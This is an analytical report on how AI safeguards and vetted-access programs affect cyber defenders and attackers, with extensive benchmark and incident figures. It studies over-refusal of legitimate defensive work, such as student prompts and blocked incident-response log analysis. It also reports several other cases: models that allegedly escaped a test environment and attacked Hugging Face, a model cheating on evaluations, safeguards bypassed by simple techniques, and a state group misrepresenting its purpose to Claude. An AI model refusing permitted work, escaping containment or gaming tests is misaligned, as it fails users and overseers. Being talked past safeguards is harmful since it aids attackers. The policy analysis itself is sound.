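The attack vocabulary was eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The researchers call the prompts with and without these words semantically equivalent, but they were different prompts by different students, and a student who writes "payload" may also be asking for something riskier. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the words. Most refusals, roughly 250 of the 291, were to prompts with none of them.

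The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorization scored 0.57. Another that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted more to the subject of a request than to single words, so a defender can't always avoid a refusal by leaving out the word "exploit".

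The researchers suspect that claims of authorization, such as being on the "blue team" (the defending side), backfired because attackers often make them to trick a model. To test this, they rewrote prompts without the claim, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, but the researchers describe rewriting prompts that a model had already refused, and a model whose answers vary might have accepted some of those prompts unchanged on a second try.

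The study's most dramatic figure is a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization. By the same arithmetic, that rate is based on only about ten prompts.

One of the rewritten prompts also shows that attack and defense can be hard to tell apart. A student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds, to train a team for a competition. Llama refused the original request but helped with a version that mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" and improving skills. The student's purpose was legitimate, but most people would use a program that guesses passwords across a whole network to attack it, so not every refusal in the data was obviously a mistake.

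The researchers also used keywords to sort prompts into tasks, so the differences between tasks are approximate. A prompt that mentioned both malware and a firewall counted only as malware analysis, because that category came first on the list.

Three of the researchers checked the program that detected refusals by reading 200 answers. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%, and the researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That doesn't quite follow, because the program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained a much higher share of refusals. The figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 35 answers in the sample and missed about 5 refusals. Unflagged answers are much more common in the full set, so the missed refusals there could roughly cancel out the false alarms. The overall rate of 12.2% may be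 about right even though many individual labels are wrong.

It is unclear how much the refusals hurt the students, because the researchers say they compared each team's refusal rate with its score but report no result. A person can reword a refused request or do the task by hand. The researchers worry more about automated agents, which may fail at the task and leave a system exposed.

The rates can't be assumed to apply to 2026 models. OpenAI claims that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim covers all kinds of requests, not security specifically. The filters around newer models can also block work that the model itself would have accepted.

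### Responders locked out during a break-in

Filters of this kind hindered an emergency response in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, discovered that an intruder had been inside its systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on the machine that processed it. From there the intruder collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters. AI agents carried out the whole attack.

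Hugging Face's team wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face doesn't name the models.

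The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says its agents then did in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the attack data or stolen credentials left the company.

In the student competition, log analysis was the only task that models never refused. The Hugging Face team was also analyzing logs, but its logs were full of live attack code. Whether a model refuses can depend as much on what a defender gives it to read as on the task.

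The lockout probably delayed Hugging Face only briefly. The company detected the intrusion and published its account within the same week, so the delay can't have lasted more than a few days and may have been much shorter. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the hardware to run a large model and staff who know how. A hospital locked out in the same way might have had to read the log by hand or wait for a contractor. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

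At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. It could say only that the attacker wasn't bound by any usage policy, while the safeguards had blocked Hugging Face's own investigation. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the attackers were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from an internal test environment. So the case shows that restrictions hindered a defender, but it is poor evidence that they fail to hinder criminals.

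Hugging Face did not draw that conclusion either. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," it wrote, and it shared its experience with the providers. In its view, the safeguards had failed because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

The best reply to many complaints about refusals is that the provider needed better information about the request. It could have safely let Hugging Face's logs through if it had known who was sending them and why. Providers could check users in advance, or build filters that judge requests better, and keep the dangerous abilities closed to everyone else. A filter might, for example, treat a request to explain an existing attack command differently from a request to write a new one. The explanation would tell the command's author nothing new, although it could still teach a less skilled attacker to copy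 it.

The check has to take place outside the conversation, because anyone can type that they are authorized.

A second break-in, in October, tested this remedy in a small way. OpenCode makes a popular AI coding agent and runs Console, a web service where teams store the keys that give them access to AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console's users and that OpenCode confirmed it on October 17, the day after it happened. Some customers found hundreds of dollars in charges they hadn't made, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

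Attackers tried to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours. OpenCode's team used AI agents to defend them, but the underlying models began to refuse when the agents had to analyze malicious code. OpenCode later got access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for approved defenders, and its co-founder Dax Raad says this improved the investigation. His statement is the only evidence of the improvement, since UA.News gives no figures.

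Raad's account supports the reply, since vetting removed at least some of the obstacle. But the approval came after the refusals began, and OpenCode had to do part of the work without it. An incident responder may have only hours to act, so even a quick approval can come too late if they apply after the attack starts.

The attackers had got in through an old system that OpenCode was already planning to shut down, so the refusals didn't cause the breach. Shutting that system down sooner would have helped more than any model and would have required no restricted capabilities.

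### What approval leaves blocked

OpenAI divides its approved defenders into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, the tier for most of them, removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds the specialized security models. OpenAI says Blue supports tasks including finding vulnerabilities, analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches, which cover most of the work described so far.

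Exploit writing is the large exception. In OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, Sol completed almost none, with or without Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model, completed 57.3%, far fewer than its successor. Until August, even defenders with OpenAI's most permissive model would have been refused on more than two-fifths of such requests. OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers had complained about these refusals.

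One of the requests in OpenAI's comparison was for a program that bypasses the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. A thief could use it to take over accounts, and a penetration tester could use it to show a company what an intruder would get from an employee's laptop. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did Sol, with and without Blue.

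A November test shows an even sharper divide. *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, kv.by's Russian-language account of OpenAI's results, describes RemoteExploitBench, a benchmark in which models must produce working exploits against known flaws in widely used programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. The programs run in a controlled environment. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them, even with Blue access.

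The gap was much smaller for finding flaws. In a test on web applications whose source code the models couldn't see, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the planted problems and Astra found 32%. A defender using the general model may therefore lose fairly little when looking for flaws, but may get no help proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and chose tasks on which its products differ, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary security team is refused.

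They do raise a question about whether OpenAI has narrowed what approved defenders can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that in the React example from the spring, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit for vetted users in the middle of three tiers. By November, Astra was refusing what looks like the same kind of work at the corresponding tier. OpenAI has more reason to be careful with Astra, which it rates Critical. But a security team that moved from GPT-5.5 to Astra could have gained a more capable model and lost the ability to test its patches with an exploit.

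Max Justicz, chief technology officer of the startup Charge Robotics, who looks for software flaws as a hobby, had the impression that Blue was becoming less useful for finding them. In Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, he describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol a piece of code in which he had found a bug years earlier and asking it to find others as bad or worse. Two hours later, it had found a flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. Justicz had used Blue for this, and he says OpenAI has since "nerfed" it.

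This is one person's impression, and Blue was still powerful enough for him to find a severe flaw with very little effort. He also says he only had to upload a photo of his driver's license to join. A license shows who someone is but doesn't show what they will do with an exploit. If OpenAI admits people on that basis, it has good reason to limit what they can do, but professionals in the same tier then face limits meant for people OpenAI knows less about. Stricter checks would let OpenAI offer more to the people it admits, but fewer defenders would qualify.

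Other complaints about Blue concern confidentiality. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI told members it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers were angry because they feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

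Even by Matin's account, approved defenders must accept that OpenAI may examine their work. This can be a serious obstacle for an incident responder whose logs contain a client's passwords. Help Net Security noted in April that OpenAI's more permissive models may also come with limits for customers who require it to keep none of their data. Such a customer could pass every identity check and still be unable to use the model on a case. Hugging Face avoided the problem by running a model itself.

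### How much delay is left

The restriction causes little or no delay for someone reading ordinary logs or installing patches, with or without approval. An incident responder who already has Blue access when an attack begins should also lose little time, unless confidentiality rules out a hosted model. A responder who has to apply during the attack loses however long approval takes.

Defenders who write exploits can wait much longer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1 and announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first for a limited number of Red customers. For about nine weeks, the best model OpenAI openly offered them for this work was presumably GPT-5.6-Cyber. It scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, while its successor scored 48.5%. These defenders therefore had only part of the newer model's exploit-writing ability during the wait, and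 Blue users still had almost none of it.

It is hard to know how much work such a gap delays. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published his remark in its announcement, so it is probably one of the better results. It suggests that a specialist who waits two months for a new model could lose weeks of progress on a hard problem, though an ordinary security team would never notice the delay.

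When a developer withholds a model, the delay for defenders also depends on how soon a rival offers a comparable one. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations in April 2026. Before June, OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. Mythos completed it in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single expert-level tasks. A vetted defender whom Anthropic had turned away could therefore get a comparable model from OpenAI in under two months.

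A defender can still finish on time when one tool arrives late. In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, finding flaws faster achieves little when patching is the bottleneck, and the Linux search may have been such a case. Help Net Security reports that ten days after the search began, the kernel's maintainers had accepted patches for 61 of the flaws, and another 43 had patches waiting. Security researchers at OpenAI were still reviewing every exploit and patch before sending it on. The agents had found and reproduced the flaws in less than two days, so most of the remaining time went into work that a less restricted model wouldn't have sped up much.

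## Whether restrictions slow attackers as much as defenders

An attacker who can't use a restricted model may still get the same capability another way. A rival developer may sell a comparable model with weaker controls or release an equally capable open-weight model. Some attackers can steal a model or use someone else's access to it, and others can deceive a hosted model into helping them. A restriction delays each attacker only until the first of these methods works. This delay is the variable *a* in the exposure-window arithmetic.

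Releases by rivals have public dates, but theft and misuse are usually discovered late, if at all, so any estimate for those routes is much less reliable.

### From Mythos Preview to an open-weight match

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it on the same day, which *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) gives as April 7, 2026.

OpenAI was the first to come close to Mythos. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, and a source familiar with the model called it roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Mythos further ahead of the general GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos now finished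 the simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, though ten attempts each are too few to rule out luck. Mythos also completed three of ten attacks on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had managed before.

OpenAI's offer did little for attackers, because OpenAI limited it to vetted users and still blocked requests to steal credentials or write malware. A rival's model gives attackers the capability they are waiting for only if the rival controls it less strictly.

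The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. SecureWorld's *Alert* soon claimed that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs and that restricting Mythos had apparently failed to slow adversaries. If the two models did match, the delay was ten weeks. But Mythos Preview could do more than find bugs, and the research group Epoch AI considers it a major advance in exploit development. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 lower than SecureWorld did. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview.

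Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. If this account of the training is complete, Anthropic could hardly have prevented this progress by choosing its customers more carefully.

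Even Z.ai held back its model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone could download the weights from about the end of August, a little under five months after the Mythos announcement.

Anthropic accepts that the gap has closed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on September 29, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports the results of one of Anthropic's tests, in which models tried to exploit flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

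A second Anthropic test measured how often a model could take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos on 6%, while two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.3 attempted only 100 tasks, so it succeeded four times. As of late September, the evidence that open-weight models matched Mythos came from a single family.

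Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in describing the model as dangerous. Other testers support parts of its account:

- CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on September 17. Tom's Hardware relates that CAISI also found its exploit-building similar to that of Mythos.
- The security company Irregular ran it through 13 realistic attack scenarios. It refused none and completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.
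- Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to develop attack code more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Some of Irregular's scores may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on a company's private code. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, it found that the model often recalled the original code, which contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Closed models also do this, so the comparison between GLM-5.3 and closed models may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

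By August, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5. In Z.ai's own unverified tests, GLM-5.3 found slightly more flaws than Mythos 5 but completed only 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Attackers had roughly caught up with what Anthropic withheld in April, but vetted defenders could by then use a better model.

### How long the lag usually is

To estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, researchers find the closed model that performed about as well and count the months between the two releases. Using this method, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

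The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two kinds of test that produced the range. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 separate tasks, such as reverse engineering or breaking encryption. It only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the second result less because it used fewer scenarios. A model may also fail a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it could carry out each step. Neither test includes defenders who try to stop the model.

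The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the research firm Lyptus, based on a different set of 291 tasks. The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
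|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | released January to September 2025 | internal cyber evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus | several | 291 offensive tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | separate tasks | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attack | about 7 months |
| CAISI (months counted from release dates) | GLM-5.2 | cyber evaluations | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | combined benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

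Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that the best open-weight model scored like the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. That gap is slightly longer than the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3, possibly because of the starting date. If the gap is counted back from October 23, it reaches late March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two findings would agree. If it is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, it reaches the first two months of the year, which would mean that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

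AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, an attacker limited to open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier can automate tasks only about a third to just over half as long as frontier models can. This is a real handicap in a long intrusion, but it matters much less for a short job such as adapting a published exploit.

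Attackers can make up for part of the delay by spending more on computing. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3 hours with a budget of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. At the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus measured, that gain equals about ten months of progress. An open-weight model may gain less from extra computing, and defenders can buy it too. Still, an attacker who can pay for more computing may do as well with a slightly older model as a poorer attacker does with the newest.

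The average lag is a poor guide to how long a particular restriction will hold. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, so a developer six months behind that trend would have needed about thirteen months to match it. Z.ai apparently matched it with GLM-5.3 in fewer than five. Perhaps the whole field sped up, or the tests on which GLM-5.3 matched Mythos overstate its ability. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether Mythos was a one-time jump or part of a faster trend.

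### Saxe's case for releasing models widely

If open-weight models arrive within months anyway, a developer could watch its users closely instead of restricting access, as the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) recommends in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He says attackers already have powerful tools because they can run open-weight models, remove the safety training and train them further for attacks. They are unlikely to rely on closed models whose developers have teams monitoring for abuse and blocking it. He also argues that defenders would gain more from wide access because they far outnumber attackers, have many more of the chips that run AI, and control the software under attack.

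Saxe adds that skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organization they choose, so they can carry on as before. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. He also notes that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without completely changing how they work.

Saxe's point about skilled teams doesn't extend to everybody else. The best argument Baloo found for restriction concerns people who could attack only with a model's help, and Saxe doesn't estimate how many there are. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he worries that privately run AI could let a wide range of attackers each manage a team of hacking agents. He also describes a black market of access brokers and weapons sellers, which could supply a capability to people who would never install a large model themselves.

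Defenders' advantage in numbers is also smaller than it looks. A hospital's security team protects only that hospital, while one attacker can run the same exploit against hundreds of organizations.

Saxe is probably right that most break-ins don't require a model like Mythos. He says attackers get into most networks through exposed administration pages, accounts without a second login step and software with known flaws. Restricting exploit-building models does little to slow attackers or defenders in these cases.

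He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, which nobody can monitor. He concedes that this would give attackers more capability "in the shadows". He accepts this because companies would otherwise run Chinese models with permission to execute commands on their servers, which he considers the larger danger. That argument is about dependence on China, and it could be correct even if releasing the models helped attackers more than defenders.

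### Which models attackers actually use

Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored services has at least one important exception. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had misused Claude for espionage by misrepresenting the work's purpose. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. A state-backed group presumably had other tools, yet it chose a hosted American model despite the risk of discovery.

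The case also partly supports Saxe, since Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts. The choice may have looked different a year later, when the group could have downloaded GLM-5.3 and worked unobserved.

In the PaperCut campaign of 2026, an attacker using AI agents compromised at least 440 installations of the printing software in 48 countries, according to Cosandal and colleagues, who cite SC Media. They don't name the model behind the agents, so the campaign is better evidence about the speed of attacks than about models. The flaws were already public, so a restriction on finding unknown flaws would have done nothing, but a restriction on writing exploits might have slowed the first few hours.

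Booz Allen mentions a third case, in which suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country in mid-August. Its account also does not name the model, and Booz Allen is a consultancy that is urging the United States to invest more in such tools.

Public reports of misused hosted models will tend to outnumber reports of misused open-weight ones, whichever kind attackers prefer. A company that hosts a model can see its users' requests, so it can discover abuse and report it, but no developer can see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on private machines. The same problem affects Saxe's reassurance that AI has so far mostly improved existing tactics, because he relies partly on threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. He also wrote in July, before the August and PaperCut attacks came to light.

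Attackers can get these capabilities sooner through hosted models than through open-weight ones. Anthropic said in late May that it would soon offer models with Mythos-level cyber capabilities to all customers, with stronger safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). For a time in June, anyone could sign up for the resulting model, Claude Fable 5. An attacker who could get past its safeguards would have waited about two months, instead of nearly five for an open-weight model.

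It is unknown how many attackers could get past the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic ran these tests, which included its own models, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, the results suggest that safeguards on a hosted model can hold off a casual attacker for longer than those on an open-weight model.

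Theft could nearly eliminate the delay for attackers. eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* mentions a report that at least one unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying it, because the developer can cut off access once it finds out. A thief with a copy could keep using it indefinitely, but would need the hardware and staff to run it, so this threat probably comes more from states than from ordinary criminals.

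### Delays by type of attacker

The estimates below are of the time needed, counted from April 7, 2026, to reach Mythos Preview's level of exploit-building. The five-month figures come from GLM-5.3's release, and the other estimates are guesses.

| Attacker | Likely delay | What the guess depends on |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies with their own exploit writers | 0 to 5 months | Whether staff or a stolen model can replace the restricted one |
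| Well-funded criminal groups | 2 to 5 months | Whether any of them got past the safeguards on hosted models in June |
| Hacktivists, thrill seekers and petty criminals | 5 months to a year or more | How soon somebody sells the capability as a simple tool |
| Insiders | none | Whether they need an exploit at all, given the access they already have |

If GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview, as one reading of Epoch's index implies, the five-month figures understate the delay. Cost could also lengthen the delay for the least skilled attackers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, and Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered copy at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. But attackers may not need the full model. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with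 eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

Defenders' waits vary just as much. The organizations Anthropic selected got Mythos Preview immediately, and some of those OpenAI approved got a near equivalent about a month later. Both groups got access before most criminals did. A company that neither developer had approved could use GPT-5.5 and later Fable 5 with their safeguards on. It had to wait for GLM-5.3 to get a comparable model without those safeguards, and criminals could download GLM-5.3 on the same day.

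## How early access for vetted defenders is organized

*Differential access* means deciding who may use a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. How long a defender waits depends on who may apply for early access, what approved applicants may use, and how long approval takes.

### A framework that came before the programs

In May 2025, nine months before OpenAI began vetting defenders, a group of researchers proposed a framework for differential access to models with strong cyber capabilities. They thought developers looked mainly at how attackers could misuse a capability and didn't systematically check whether important defenders could adopt it safely. They wanted defenders to have some advantage even under the tightest restrictions, because attackers might steal a model, build their own, or use an open-weight model slightly behind the best.

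A developer can take one of three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more capable:

- *Promote access* suits low-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with discounts.
- *Manage access* suits medium and higher risks. The developer checks who its users are and lets the more trusted ones do more.
- *Deny by default* suits the highest risks, such as a model that would let a poorly funded criminal group attack like a state. Only a few defenders get in, under close monitoring. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments do.

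Open release also gives criminals the capability, but the researchers think it can make sense once open-weight models are just as capable, because withholding a model then keeps little from attackers. By that reasoning, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, developers had much less to gain from withholding a model at Mythos Preview's level.

Managed access involves paperwork that can slow legitimate defenders, and it may widen the gap between rich and poor organizations. Denial by default risks an offensive overhang. It also makes the few approved organizations attractive targets, because breaking into one could give an attacker the model.

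The researchers sketch a possible system of managed tiers. Makers of operating systems and large security vendors would get nearly full access, including help with automating plainly malicious operations. Startups, smaller vendors and independent researchers could have the model write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not plan an attack on a target of their choosing. The ordinary safeguards would still apply to everyone else.

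### Six steps from a model to a list of users

The framework divides the decision into six steps. The developer assesses the model's cyber capabilities, sets a goal, selects defenders who can achieve it and chooses one of the three approaches. It then makes organizational arrangements, such as training and pricing, and sets up the technical controls.

For the first step, the researchers suggest a scale used by the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, while tools that other companies build around the model can raise it cheaply.

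The researchers use the level as a stand-in for risk because the other factors are hard to estimate. They acknowledge that the real risk also depends on how easily each side can adopt the capability, what resources each has and how much damage an attack could do. This is practical, but the level alone doesn't show which side gains more. A model that is expert at spotting intruders could get the same score as one that is expert at writing exploits, although the first is much safer to release. The researchers partly correct for this by also asking developers to compare a model's offensive and defensive uses.

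The goal in the second step has to be specific enough to narrow the list of users. For example, "reducing security flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates. The obvious users for catching mistakes in new code are the programmers and the platforms they work on, while independent security researchers may be a better choice for cleaning up old code.

The researchers then judge defenders by *criticality*, meaning how much other people depend on them, and *maturity*, meaning how well they protect themselves and how readily they can put AI to use. These produce an order of priority:

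- Keystone defenders are both critical and mature. Examples include Apple, Microsoft, the large cloud companies and government cybersecurity agencies.
- Low-maturity critical actors, such as many energy and water companies, provide essential services but lack the staff or systems to adopt new tools easily.
- Force multipliers are less critical themselves but skilled enough to help many others. Independent security researchers belong here, and they come after the first two groups.

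The SolarWinds attack shows why criticality matters. Intruders inserted malicious code into an ordinary update from one software supplier, and the update reached about 18,000 organizations. Better security at that one company could have protected all of them.

The framework strongly recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organizations that meet minimum standards, including moderate security, monitoring of how staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents. A small water utility may well fail to meet these standards, even though the framework gives it high priority. The main solution is to help such organizations through an intermediary. A security company that already monitors the networks of hundreds of customers can use the model for all of them without any of them having to qualify.

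Even the strongest defenders still lag in adopting AI after they get access. The researchers expect keystone organizations to adopt it eventually without much prompting, but often more slowly than attackers because of old systems, untrained staff and uncertainty about what regulators will allow.

### Four schemes, and testing as a service

The framework ends with four example schemes:

- A program for startups and established vendors gives many of them early access and financial incentives to build security products for critical infrastructure.
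- An authorization program lets a large number of security researchers use dual-use abilities, such as exploit writing, on open-source software while the developer monitors them.
- A rapid-response group brings together a small number of keystone defenders to fix flaws and try out new capabilities quickly.
- A testing service attacks defenders' systems on their behalf and reports what it finds.

The testing service is the only one designed to deny access by default. Its operator, which might be a government, lets very few people use the model. When an organization asks for a test, they run the kinds of attacks a state might attempt against it, then give it the findings but not access to the model.

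This weakens the symmetry objection for one kind of work, finding flaws in a defender's own systems. The defender can learn about them on the day the model is ready, even if the model stays restricted for years. But the defender has to let the operator into its systems, and the operator can test only a limited number of organizations at once. A service with a waiting list is also little use to an incident responder with an intruder in the network. The findings are sensitive too, since a list of unrepaired flaws would save an attacker most of the work of finding them.

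OpenAI's Linux search already worked somewhat like this. OpenAI ran the model itself and sent its findings and proposed patches to the kernel's maintainers, who could benefit without joining any program. According to The Vanguard USA, an OpenAI researcher said the company was devoting a significant share of its best computing resources to such work on open-source software, free of charge. But the maintainers don't control which code OpenAI searches next, and they can't ask the model follow-up questions.

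### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's program is closer to managed access. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered individuals an automated identity check that reduced refusals and gave a limited set of organizations more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added tiers, the highest of which unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that individuals could verify themselves online, while companies had to ask their OpenAI representative. Customers already in the program had to apply separately for a higher tier.

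By May OpenAI had three levels of access, and the React request described earlier shows how they differ. At the default level, the system may flag the conversation as a possible security risk and suggest rephrasing the request or applying for vetting. A vetted user gets the exploit and a practice server to test a fix on.

If that user then asks for a test on a live website, GPT-5.5 suggests testing systems that the user owns instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, accepts the request. In the answer OpenAI published, the model prepares the live test but reports success only against the practice server.

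The boundary between the second and third levels is close to the one the researchers had sketched a year earlier, with an exploit allowed as proof but no attack on a named target. GPT-5.5-Cyber can't tell from the request for a live test who owns the website, so OpenAI relies on what it already knows about the account and on rules about approved use. Even at the second level, OpenAI kept blocking requests to steal credentials, hide inside a system, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

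OpenAI didn't intend the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its top access tier, to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Mainly, it refused fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI told most defenders to use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with vetted access.

That had changed by November. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Defenders in a lower tier now have a less capable model as well as tighter restrictions, so rewording a request or finding a more permissive setting can't fully make up for the difference.

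### Daybreak's tiers and checks

OpenAI reorganized the program in August into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows the levels as of November 5, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber.

| Level | Main models | Intended work | How a user gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-6 Astra with full safeguards | General use, including code review | No special approval |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with fewer filters | Finding flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Application and identity check |
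| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Exploit development, authorized break-in tests | Separate approval and setup |
| Selected Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber | The most advanced security research | OpenAI's choice |

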